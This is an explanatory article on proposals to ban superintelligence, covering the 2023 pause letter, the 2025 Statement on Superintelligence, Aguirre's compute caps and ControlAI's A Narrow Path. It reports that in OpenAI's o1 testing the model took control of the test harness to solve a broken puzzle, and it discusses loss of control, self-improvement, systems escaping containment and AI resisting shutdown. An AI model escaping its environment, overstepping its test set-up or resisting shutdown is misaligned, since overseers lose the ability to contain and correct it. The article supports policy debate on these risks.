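# Proposals to ban the development of superintelligence

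## What a ban on superintelligence means and how the idea arose

A ban on superintelligence would be a law or treaty forbidding anyone to build AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. As of December 2026, it remains a proposal. The demand for a ban took shape in 2023, when thousands of people signed a call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and a few writers replied that six months would not help. Most supporters of a ban worry that people could not control such a system once it existed, and might lose their future or their lives to it. Supporters disagree a good deal about what exactly the law should forbid, how to check compliance, and what conditions should be met before governments lift the ban.

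### Superintelligence, AGI and compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the level below superintelligence, meaning AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. The term is hard to pin down because people's abilities vary too much for there to be a single "human level", and because a machine may be far better than everyone at one task and well behind people at another. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) mentions a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that reportedly defined AGI by the money it would bring OpenAI, $100 billion. His own definition combines high autonomy (acting without supervision), high generality (breadth of tasks) and high intelligence (competence at them), all at or above the level of top human experts. No single person meets this standard, which requires the combined skill of many leading experts. Aguirre defines superintelligence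 as anything beyond that level. A law banning AGI in this sense would therefore apply to less capable systems than a law banning only superintelligence.

Developers make these systems by training them. A modern AI model is a neural network, an enormous set of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training software makes a huge number of small adjustments to the weights to improve the network's score on a task. The developer then runs the trained model for users, which engineers call inference. Both training and inference require calculation, called "compute".

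Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP counts the total operations performed, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. A data centre working at 10²⁰ FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 20 zeros) would need about 116 days to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in the spring of 2023, took roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre estimates that if every person on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without rest, they would need around a billion years to match the training of a model of that class.

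Running a model takes far less compute than training it, at least for a quick reply. By Aguirre's rough estimate, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is enough for a model like GPT-4 to handle text as fast as a person does. Newer models, however, work through a problem at length before they answer, which improves their answers but takes much more compute. He estimates that OpenAI's o3 uses 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on one puzzle in the ARC-AGI reasoning test, which takes a competent person perhaps ten to a hundred seconds. A model's ability therefore depends partly on how much compute went into training it and partly on how much it uses each time it runs, which makes it harder to write a limit into law.

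### Bans, pauses and safeguards

The compute thresholds now in force require developers to have safeguards, and a developer who meets the requirements may build the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer takes on additional obligations. Before the government revoked it, a United States executive order also let developers go ahead but required them to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

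A pause is a halt for a set time, or until some stated regulatory step is complete. A ban applies regardless of the safeguards the builder offers, and lasts until the authority behind it changes the rule. Most ban proposals include a condition for lifting the ban, which makes them much like an open-ended pause that ends only on proof of safety. As a result, people use the terms inconsistently. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a "prohibition", but the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, used the word "moratorium" for it in its newsletter. In practice, a pause and a ban differ in what happens if nobody acts. Work resumes when a six-month pause runs out unless somebody objects, whereas under a ban it stays illegal until somebody makes the case for lifting it.

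### Where to draw the line

Any of these rules needs a line that a developer must not cross, or must not cross without precautions. The obvious way to draw it is to forbid "superintelligence" itself, so that the rule covers exactly the capability people fear. But an inspector then has to be able to tell whether a system has that capability, and may only find out after someone has built it.

A second approach is to ban precursor capabilities, meaning abilities that lawmakers expect to lead to superintelligence. The usual example is skill at improving other AI systems. This could start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from 2024, takes this approach. The drawback is that the rule also bans systems that are not themselves superintelligent and may be useful.

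The law can cap compute instead of capability, by limiting the FLOP used in training or the FLOP/s at which a system runs. Compute is then a measurable proxy for capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how a pause might work, acknowledges that the proxy is indirect. It argues that the proxy is still practical, because tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures that nobody has thought to test for, while a compute threshold is objective and lets regulators step in early.

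Proposals to prevent superintelligence set very different limits on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the main proposals for international agreements. One draft treaty would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, while Aguirre's essay proposes a cap of 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. The lower cap is a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, so it would forbid another training run of that size. The higher cap is fifty times GPT-4's total. The gap is partly due to different safety margins, and it suggests that nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need.

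Developers could also get around a cap on training compute by using more compute to run a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP, which might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if its owner multiplied the compute used to run it by ten thousand. The paper adds that an older model may not make good use of so much extra compute unless researchers first do substantial work on it. This loophole is one reason to cap running speed as well as training, as Aguirre does.

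### From a six-month pause to a ban

The campaign began on 29 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit Aguirre helped to found, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the compute they used, and the signatories said that point had come.

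The request was modest in some ways. The signatories said they did not want to stop AI development in general, and they cited as precedents other fields where society had held back, including human cloning and changes to the human germline. But their threshold was odd, because "more powerful than GPT-4" compares a future system with one company's product, and the letter gives no measure of power that an outsider could use to settle a dispute. The letter also did not say what should happen if the protocols were not ready after six months.

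The letter's page shows 31,810 signatures, but the laboratories continued their work. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. That is about twenty-five times GPT-4's total and half of the highest cap mentioned above.

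Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, had refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in TIME, called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He wanted a ceiling on training compute that would be lowered over the years as algorithms became more efficient. He wrote that everyone would die if developers went ahead. He rejected a short pause because he thought humanity was "not on track to be significantly readier in the foreseeable future", so a halt with an end date would only postpone the disaster.

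Yudkowsky's proposal for dealing with a state that refuses to comply drew the most attention. He argued that other states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. One reader of a copy posted on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that the article had come up at a White House press briefing. Another was alarmed by what they took to be a call to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. Yudkowsky had recognised that a worldwide ban depends on how it deals with countries that stay out. The pause letter, which referred to "all key actors", had not addressed this problem.

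Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no rule or other remedy and does not say who should act. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) observed that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. The organisers kept the statement short because they wanted people who took the danger seriously to see how many others did too.

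The statement's signatories mattered more than its wording. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on 30 May, lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, together with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders had not signed. Campaigners for a ban have relied on those signatures ever since. Aguirre cites them as evidence that the people building advanced AI do not dispute the risk. That is a fair reading of what they signed, but signing did not imply support for a ban. Someone can consider extinction a priority and still think the best response is to build the technology carefully, and the three companies have continued to build it.

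Aguirre published the first edition of his essay in November 2023. He closes by advising humanity not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI: "Not now, perhaps not ever." Of the four texts from that year, his comes closest to a draft rule, because it proposes limits, a means of enforcing them and a way to lift them. The limits were a worldwide cap on the total compute used to make any one neural network, including the compute used to prepare its data and to make any older networks it reuses, and a second cap on how fast the network runs.

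Aguirre chose compute because he thought a limit on capability or risk would be hard to define and harder to apply. Training compute had tracked the ability of general-purpose systems well, and auditors could count it. It was also scarce, and Aguirre compared it to enriched uranium. One firm, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch the relevant chips, and another, TSMC of Taiwan, makes essentially all of the chips. An agency set up by international agreement would keep a registry and receive usage data from the hardware. Operators of large systems would need its permission to run blocks of computation, so it could enforce the limit by refusing. It could also lower the cap if algorithms improved, or raise it if that became safe. For raising it, Aguirre suggested requiring "provable safety guarantees", a standard well above what anyone can offer for today's neural networks.

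Aguirre argues for accepting such a limit because a disaster could not be undone, whereas people could still have most of any great benefits of superhuman AI later, once someone knows how to build it safely. He also thinks that AI below the cap, working with human experts, could deliver much of what people hope for, though more slowly. The argument is weakest for people who cannot wait, such as someone dying of a disease that a faster programme might have cured. Aguirre concedes that the question is whether getting such cures sooner is worth the risk.

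In the first edition, Aguirre acknowledges that a fixed compute cap would become less effective over time. He cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general-purpose AI followed the same path, then after five years a developer could do with one unit of compute what had once taken about a hundred, and the cap would permit what it was meant to forbid. Cheaper chips would add to the problem, because the rule would apply to smaller and smaller machines. He also expects that connecting enough well-made networks, each below the cap, might produce superhuman ability. He therefore presents the cap as a first step, which rules based on risk or capability might later have to replace.

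By the end of 2023, then, the main ingredients of a ban were in print, though no single text had yet joined a worked-out rule to broad public support. The proposals that followed, in order of date, are these:

- October 2024: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would forbid capabilities that lead towards superintelligence.
- March 2025: the enlarged edition of Aguirre's essay, *Keep the Future Human*, would cap compute for both training and running.
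- October 2025: the Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.
- November 2025: a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues would hold AI training below a compute cap worldwide.
- September 2026: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would write a prohibition into United States law.

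## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the argument behind it

On 22 October 2025, two and a half years after its letter asking for a six-month pause, the Future of Life Institute released the shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which should stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

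The Statement on Superintelligence makes its whole demand in thirty words. Its preamble justifies the demand on the grounds that many leading AI companies say they aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, which has raised fears ranging from the loss of people's livelihoods and liberties to human extinction.

### What the thirty words cover

A ban on developing superintelligence is stricter than a ban on selling or releasing it, because a company could not even build a system privately to see how it behaves. That makes sense if the danger starts when the system first runs. It is less clear which work the ban should cover, since the research that might lead to superintelligence also produces ordinary chatbots. Zvi Mowshowitz, a signatory who writes a newsletter on AI, suggests in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the ban should cover any action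 with a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence. Work on ordinary models could then continue. Another signatory, commenting on a copy of the post titled *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*, thought the ban should start earlier, at AGI, because anyone who had built AGI could make it superintelligent by adding hardware or running many copies.

The organisers also described superintelligence in two ways. The preamble refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Chase Hardin's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), drops "significantly" and changes "essentially all" to "most". A system that beats every mathematician, programmer and lawyer but cannot remember last week's work or manage a long project might well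 count as superintelligence under the press release's wording, but not under the preamble's.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, described a similar system in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate about the statement hosted by Liron Shapira. Tegmark is an MIT professor and co-founder of the institute. Ball imagined AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, reasoned about law better than anyone and sped up AI research. He expected it by roughly 2030 and thought it could exist without the dangers Tegmark feared. The press release's wording might ban such a system even if the preamble's wouldn't. The preamble is the better guide to what people agreed to, since it appears on the page they signed.

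Both conditions for lifting the ban are minimum requirements. Governments could keep the ban after both were met, and a system that every scientist trusted would stay illegal if the public did not want it. The signatories did not specify which scientists count or how to measure their agreement. In a comment on Tegmark's post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025), someone who had signed the 2023 extinction statement wrote that they would happily have signed the first condition alone. They objected to the second because they did not want polls or a vote to settle a critical decision, though they accepted that the text does not require a vote.

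The Statement on Superintelligence does not specify an enforcer, a penalty or a compute limit. It also leaves open whether national laws or a treaty should come first, and what to do about a country that refuses to accept a ban, a problem Yudkowsky tried to address in 2023.

### Who signed and who did not

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement, also signed this one. Hardin's list also includes Mike Mullen, the top US military officer under George W. Bush and Barack Obama; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck; two evangelical leaders; the Pope's AI adviser; Prince Harry and Meghan; and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, adds seven former members of Congress from both parties and researchers from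 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day and almost 65,000 in that newsletter. The statement's page gives 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of its open letters, which also includes a declaration from March 2026, gives 134,015. Neither total is dated, so the lower one may be older, but it is safer to cite because its source specifies what it includes.

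Tegmark writes that he personally invited all the heads of the leading American AI companies and that none signed, although some had signed the extinction statement. He concludes that people worried about AI are now split between those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who do not want to race. One employee of a top company told Tegmark that he would sign if he did not fear for his career. Tegmark offered such people a conditional signature, which would count only if enough colleagues joined them.

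His two camps leave out some positions. One commenter wanted a strong attempt at global coordination, with safety research in case that attempt failed, but thought a relatively responsible company should not stop alone. A chief executive could hold that view and decline to sign without wanting a race.

### The argument most signatories share

The preamble and the signatories' own comments supply an argument for the demand:

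1. Leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed within about a decade.
2. Nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control.
3. If people lost control, they could not undo the mistake.
4. AI tools that people can control would deliver most of the benefits.

The signatories conclude that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it.

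Companies' words support the first premise, though they do not always use "superintelligence" in the statement's sense. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported in November that Meta's chief had declared "Superintelligence Is Arriving". Two months earlier, IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Rebrands AI as 'Superintelligence' Drawing Supervillain Climate Backlash* (2026) described his plan to give billions of people a "personal" superintelligence, which sounds more like a product than a machine that outthinks humanity. Ball argued that campaigners cannot complain about companies' loose use of the word and also rely on those companies' forecasts. Tegmark answered that he would be just as concerned if superintelligence took ten years instead of three, so the argument can hold even if the dates are quite uncertain.

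The argument depends most on the second premise. If scientists came to agree that people could control superintelligence, the first exit condition would be met and most of the safety case for a ban would disappear. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 RUSI commentary, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, compares the situation with the first atomic test. Some of the bomb's designers feared that it would ignite the atmosphere, but they did the calculations and found this extremely unlikely. Browne says AI scientists cannot offer similar reassurance because they see no technical means of controlling systems more intelligent than people.

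Some people building the technology share part of this worry. The institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that recursive self-improvement "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". It also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The institute chose these quotations to attack Anthropic, but they still show concern within the company.

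Attempts to put a number on the danger are much less convincing. Tegmark and three MIT students modelled a method in which people try to control superintelligence through a chain of AI overseers. He reports that control failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. The result applies only to that method, and nobody has built the systems in the model. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control above 90% if governments require no safety approval. Ball puts the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. These are slightly different events, but that hardly explains the gap. Ball does not claim to know how to control superintelligence, but he doubts that developers will build the dangerous kind and expects companies to hold back a model that looked capable of overthrowing the government. Tegmark replies that the makers of thalidomide did not know the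 drug would cause severe birth defects.

The third premise explains why not knowing would justify a ban. Societies usually let people use a new technology, see what goes wrong and then regulate it. Tegmark accepts that this worked for fire and cars, but says it stops working once a single mistake is too many, as with hydrogen bombs. Browne adds that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. Ball agrees that lawsuits are no help if everyone is dead, but he has seen no persuasive account of how AI would cause extinction.

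The fourth premise determines how much people would give up under a ban. Mary-Anne Williams, a professor of innovation who signed the statement, argues that medical breakthroughs, scientific discovery and personalised education do not require superintelligence. Williams wants companies to build powerful tools that serve people, an idea close to Aguirre's "Tool AI". Tegmark's examples are AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars, which he believes could save more than a million lives a year. These examples show that tools can do a lot of good, but nobody can yet compare that good with what superintelligence might do.

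Signatories also differ on whether superintelligence is worth having. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore considers creating it immoral. Bengio talks about what scientists must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests he still sees it as a goal.

Some signatories would object even if scientists solved the control problem. According to Tegmark, Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, but Bannon worried that workers would become dependent on handouts, and religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity. A controllable superintelligence could still put everyone out of work. The numbered argument therefore supports the first exit condition better than the second, which also needs the principle that companies should not change everyone's life this much without consent. Aguirre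 appealed to this principle at the launch, complaining that no developer had asked humanity "if this is OK" and citing a poll the institute had released that day.

Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has made a similar case for caution in China's state media. He signed the 2023 pause letter and told Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao*, that a six-month pause was worth trying but too short to deal with the risks. *Superintelligence development* (2026), published by China Daily in February 2026, contains excerpts from his interview with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The editors introduced the excerpts with a note about the call for a prohibition and added that Zeng's views were not necessarily theirs.

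In the excerpts, Zeng argues that safety must come first, that countries should avoid an arms race and that an international institution should coordinate the governance of AI. He would rather slow down than risk an irreversible disaster. This supports the reasoning behind the statement, but he does not call for a ban in the excerpts. He expects today's method of training AI on human feedback to fail for superintelligence, and hopes that, in the long term, such a system could develop its own empathy and altruism. But the statement requires superintelligence to be controllable as well as safe, and a system guided by its own values might not be controllable.

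### Whether it is really a ban

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed the statement but said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say might well cause human extinction. In the debate, Tegmark similarly compared the system he wanted to the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies show that a medicine is safe enough before they sell it. Ball said this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark agreed that he had modelled it on the rules for other technologies.

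Other signatories take the word "prohibition" literally. In an article republished by Stuff South Africa, Williams calls the statement "a short, unequivocal call for a global ban", unlike the 2023 call for a temporary pause. Browne wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home, then persuade other countries to join. Journalists disagreed too. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) called it a pause, while CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* described a ban "for now".

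Williams's reading fits the text better. A company can earn a licence by showing that its own product is safe, but that would not exempt it from this prohibition, because lifting the prohibition depends on scientists in general and on the public. Russell is right that the demand includes a safety test, and as long as nobody can pass one, a ban and a strict licence have much the same effect. Their effects would differ if a company proved its system safe and the public still opposed it.

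### The complaint that it is too vague

Ball mainly objects that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that a law with a plausible definition could ban useful AI. An OpenAI employee, commenting on Tegmark's post, called the statement "vague, hard to operationalize" and feared that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy, but encouraged colleagues who disagreed to sign.

Tegmark says the vagueness was deliberate. People agreed on banning child labour before lawmakers had defined "child" or "labour", and he thinks experts can work out the details here once there is political will. Mowshowitz makes a related point about common knowledge, which exists when people know something and know that others know it too. Someone who privately opposes superintelligence may speak up after seeing that thousands of others oppose it too. For that purpose, a short statement of the goal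 works better than a draft law, which would give potential supporters more to disagree about.

This is a good defence of a petition, but it does not solve the problem of writing the law. Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and he has a point. Legislators could visit a factory and see children working, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. Tegmark answered in the debate that the law need not define superintelligence. It could instead list unacceptable outcomes, such as overthrowing the government, and require companies to show that their systems would not cause them. Regulators would still have to decide what evidence was good enough.

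The organisers have since called for more specific measures. In September 2026, the institute's policy director demanded immediate limits on recursive self-improvement in response to a joint statement by heads of state (Brakel 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). In November, Aguirre called on Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and to push for binding legislation that would make its competitors stop too. At least one signatory, the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, already had this danger in mind and said he signed because he opposed a rush to superintelligence, "especially via recursive self-improvement".

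## A Narrow Path and its ban on the capabilities that lead to superintelligence

A year before the Statement on Superintelligence, ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies governments about the risk of extinction from AI, proposed rules against recursive self-improvement in *A Narrow Path*. The plan aimed to stop anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. Its lead author was ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti. Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) announced the plan on 7 October 2024 and wrote that they had found no other plan that tried to deal with the whole problem.

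Miotti explained the 20-year figure in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He thought superintelligence could arrive within three to 15 years, and that governments would need a long time to build new institutions. A definite figure also let the authors check whether the rules, taken together, would hold for that long. He agreed with the host that, in principle, the ban should last as long as the safety problem does.

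The plan has three phases. Phase 0, "Safety", consists of national laws that countries could pass immediately. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions so that the laws survive competition between states. One would be an inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another, GUARD, would be a joint laboratory that did the riskiest permitted research under tight security and shared results with member countries once it had proved them safe. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists would learn to measure and predict machine intelligence well enough to build very capable AI that people control.

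### Why the plan bans earlier steps

The plan restricts superintelligence itself, but most of Phase 0 deals with capabilities that come before it. Miotti's main reason is that nobody can measure intelligence. He argued that if scientists could say how much intelligence makes a system uncontrollable, governments could set a limit safely below that level and allow everything under it. Engineers do this with bridges, calculating the maximum load before anyone drives across.

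AI developers have no such calculation. They know that more compute tends to produce a more capable model, but not at what point it will write software as well as a professional or become good at persuading people. Miotti said developers were still discovering new abilities in some models a year after testing them. A law that banned only superintelligence might therefore apply only after somebody had built it. ControlAI's later campaign material refers to banning the "deliberate" development of superintelligence, which would not cover a company that built it by accident. With rules on earlier steps, an inspector would at least have something to look for before superintelligence was built.

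Two of these rules also protect the rest of the system. If an AI can improve itself, it can outgrow any limit its developer has set, and if it can get out of the computer it runs on, the limits on that computer no longer matter. Miotti considered both rules necessary for any safety regime to work.

The method depends on choosing the right abilities to ban. In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, a November 2024 post on his blog dw2, the futurist David Wood called the plan's list as good a starting point as any he had seen. But he warned that some other change to existing systems might unexpectedly make them dangerous, because researchers still understand little about how new abilities emerge. He wanted any international agreement to allow for halting all AI improvements if the science went badly.

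### AIs that improve other AIs

A rule against AI improving AI could cover much of the software industry, since programs have long helped people write other programs. To narrow the rule, *A Narrow Path* coins the term "found systems" for software produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by a person. A neural network is a found system because its developers write a training program, which then finds the network's weights.

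The rule forbids found systems from improving other found systems. People may still improve AI, and hand-written programs may still optimise other hand-written programs. Miotti said the rule would also allow chip companies to use AI to design chips, and AI developers to use it to transcribe their meetings. He gave GPT-4 "considerably" helping to develop GPT-5 as an example of what the rule must prevent.

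Suppose an insurance company trains a neural network to spot fraudulent claims, and its engineers use a coding model to help write the training software. The rule is relevant because the coding model and the fraud detector are both found systems. It would not be relevant if the engineers used the coding model on the company's billing software, because people wrote that software by hand.

How much the coding model helps also matters. If the engineers leave it running overnight to design new versions of the detector, test them and keep the best, with nobody checking the changes, the company is doing what Miotti wants to stop. But an engineer might only ask the model for a faster way to load the training data, read the code it writes and paste it in, which would also improve the detector slightly.

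The podcast's host asked Miotti about a very similar case, in which an OpenAI researcher uses a language model to write code for OpenAI's own systems. Miotti replied that such cases lie on a spectrum, and that the danger grows as people delegate more of the work to a machine they do not understand. He wanted companies to adopt protocols against full recursive self-improvement and train their staff to avoid it, with courts settling borderline cases. He acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers' work.

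ControlAI later adopted wording that would give the insurer more to worry about. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief written for use in any country, would forbid an AI to build or improve other AIs, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The brief does not require the help to be considerable, so the data-loading code might be illegal. The word "particularly" also suggests that the rule could cover some hand-written systems, which the original definition was meant to exclude. The prohibitions apply to models of any size, so the fraud detector would not be exempt for being small. The regulator could delete the detector and even seek criminal charges. A cautious company would probably keep coding models away from its AI team, even though its detector has nothing to do with superintelligence.

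### Too costly or too weak

One commenter on the post by Miotti and colleagues thought the plan should drop this rule. The commenter doubted that it would prevent many dangers that the other rules missed, and expected it to be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. They would have preferred a plan that kept the other three rules and relied more on reacting to problems as they appeared.

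The authors replied that the definition of found systems greatly reduced the rule's burden, because the rule would affect only a very small share of AI activity and leave most harmless software alone. Someone then asked whether the definition included ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, since optimisation had found their weights too, and wrote that the rule was still fairly onerous if it did.

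The reply is convincing for ordinary software companies, which could carry on much as before. It is less convincing for AI developers, who would have to give up one of their most useful tools for the work they do most. The commenter's dilemma is also real. A court could read "considerably" generously and allow nearly everything short of full automation, and the rule would then do little to slow the progress that worries ControlAI. A strict reading would disrupt every AI laboratory.

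ControlAI makes its best argument for accepting that cost in *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI*, a letter sent to the US government in March 2025. The letter argues that AI companies intend to hand much of their research to AI systems once those systems are good enough, and that human researchers would then quickly lose relevance. After that handover, no company or country would control what happened. On this view, governments have to act while people still do most of the research, so the rule has to apply to systems that are not yet dangerous in themselves.

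### Systems that leave their environment

Developers usually run an AI system inside a restricted part of a computer, with access only to the files and networks it needs. The second prohibition concerns systems that can get out of that restricted area. Miotti compared them to a prisoner who can open the cell door.

Miotti's example came from OpenAI's tests of its o1 model in September 2024. The testers gave o1 a computer security puzzle that was broken and could not be solved as set up. The model gained control of the software running the test, started a new copy of the puzzle's environment and solved the puzzle there. It never left the server, and people disagreed about whether it had broken out. Miotti wanted outside inspectors, rather than the company, to settle such disputes.

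Under this rule, a developer would have to show that it was not deliberately building systems that could break out. A developer that discovered this ability in a model would have to remove or contain it. If the developer could do neither, the model should not exist. Miotti accepted that companies already have reasons to keep their systems contained, but he did not want to rely on those reasons because an AI with free access to everything is also more useful in the short term.

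Besides banning escapes, ControlAI's brief would stop an AI from using outside systems or networks even with its owner's permission, if the regulator considered the extent of that access unsafe. An assistant that reads one person's calendar would probably be allowed, but one that can spend money, send email and rent computers might not be. Its developer could not tell from the brief alone, because the brief leaves that decision to the regulator.

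### Systems that nobody can bound in advance

A Narrow Path calls an AI "unbounded" if its developer cannot say in advance what it will and will not be able to do. Miotti gave two examples of bounded systems. One is a network trained only on pictures of cancer, with no means of running code, so it is not going to hack anything. The other is AlphaFold, which is far better than people at its task but deals only with proteins.

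The rule would also allow general-purpose systems if their developers could rule out the abilities that worry the authorities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Miotti left the method to the developer, who might show that the model's training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked out any for itself. The developer could also learn to read the model's internal workings well enough to be sure that it lacks the dangerous abilities.

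This is probably the strictest of the prohibitions. Miotti said that developers of modern general-purpose models do not know what their models can do, even after testing them. If a regulator accepted this, it could not approve an ordinary chatbot until someone invented a better way to predict its abilities.

ControlAI's brief sets a somewhat easier test. It requires a "safety case", a term from other high-risk industries, which it describes as a robust argument that the AI will not use the abilities of concern. A developer could perhaps make that argument for a model that knows how to make a weapon but reliably refuses to help. Such a model would still fail under Miotti's stricter wording, which concerns what the system is able to do. ControlAI would apply the requirement to development as well as release, so a company would need at least part of its argument before it had a finished model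 to test.

### Licences for large and general systems

The remaining Phase 0 rule is a licensing system. ControlAI's brief describes three licences:

- **Training licence:** A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have to submit a plan for managing the risks, including how to shut the system down.
- **Compute licence:** Data centres and cloud companies operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need one. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were.
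- **Application licence:** A company building a product on a licensed model would need one, though approval would be automatic if the product did not make the model significantly more capable.

A developer who meets the conditions for these licences can go ahead, so they are not a ban. The training threshold is half the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so another model of that size would need permission but would not be illegal because of its size. The compute threshold is low by comparison, since a data centre running just below it would take more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Miotti also proposed limiting the total computing power in any one data centre, for a similar reason. Anyone who wanted to train an illegal model would have to smuggle in extra chips and would still need years to finish, which would give inspectors time to notice.

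Like Aguirre, Miotti recognised that better algorithms would make compute a less reliable proxy for general ability. He therefore proposed testing AI systems on tasks that remote workers do. A system that outperformed the workers would need a licence even if its training compute was below the threshold. Governments would first have to develop these tests.

A national regulator would enforce these rules. ControlAI suggests giving the job to the AI safety institutes that several governments have already set up, though they would need new legal powers. A board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model. For the United States, ControlAI proposes a commission with roughly equal numbers from each party, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. Fees from the companies it regulates could fund it.

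### Differing definitions of superintelligence

In 2025, entrants in a policy contest run by Apart Research, an AI safety group, looked for weaknesses in the plan. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses machine-written summaries, lists one entry that set out ways the plan could fail and possible objections to it. Another entry examined how the plan would work under China's political system.

ControlAI's definition of superintelligence is inconsistent, which weakens its proposal. In the interview, Miotti described superintelligence as AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, and later as AI smarter than any human, or than most humans combined. The campaign's website refers to systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The policy brief says only that AI must not surpass human intelligence "in general tasks". Under the brief, a regulator might ban a system that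 does most office work better than a typical employee, while the website's definition would allow far more capable systems.

### From the plan to draft bills

ControlAI has since turned the plan into a lobbying campaign, *The Direct Institutional Plan*. The campaign's two steps are to design policies against superintelligence and its precursors, and then to tell everyone involved in the democratic process about them and ask each person to take a position. Individual countries would pass their own laws first, and ControlAI hopes these would build enough pressure for a treaty. Anyone can take part by contacting their representatives.

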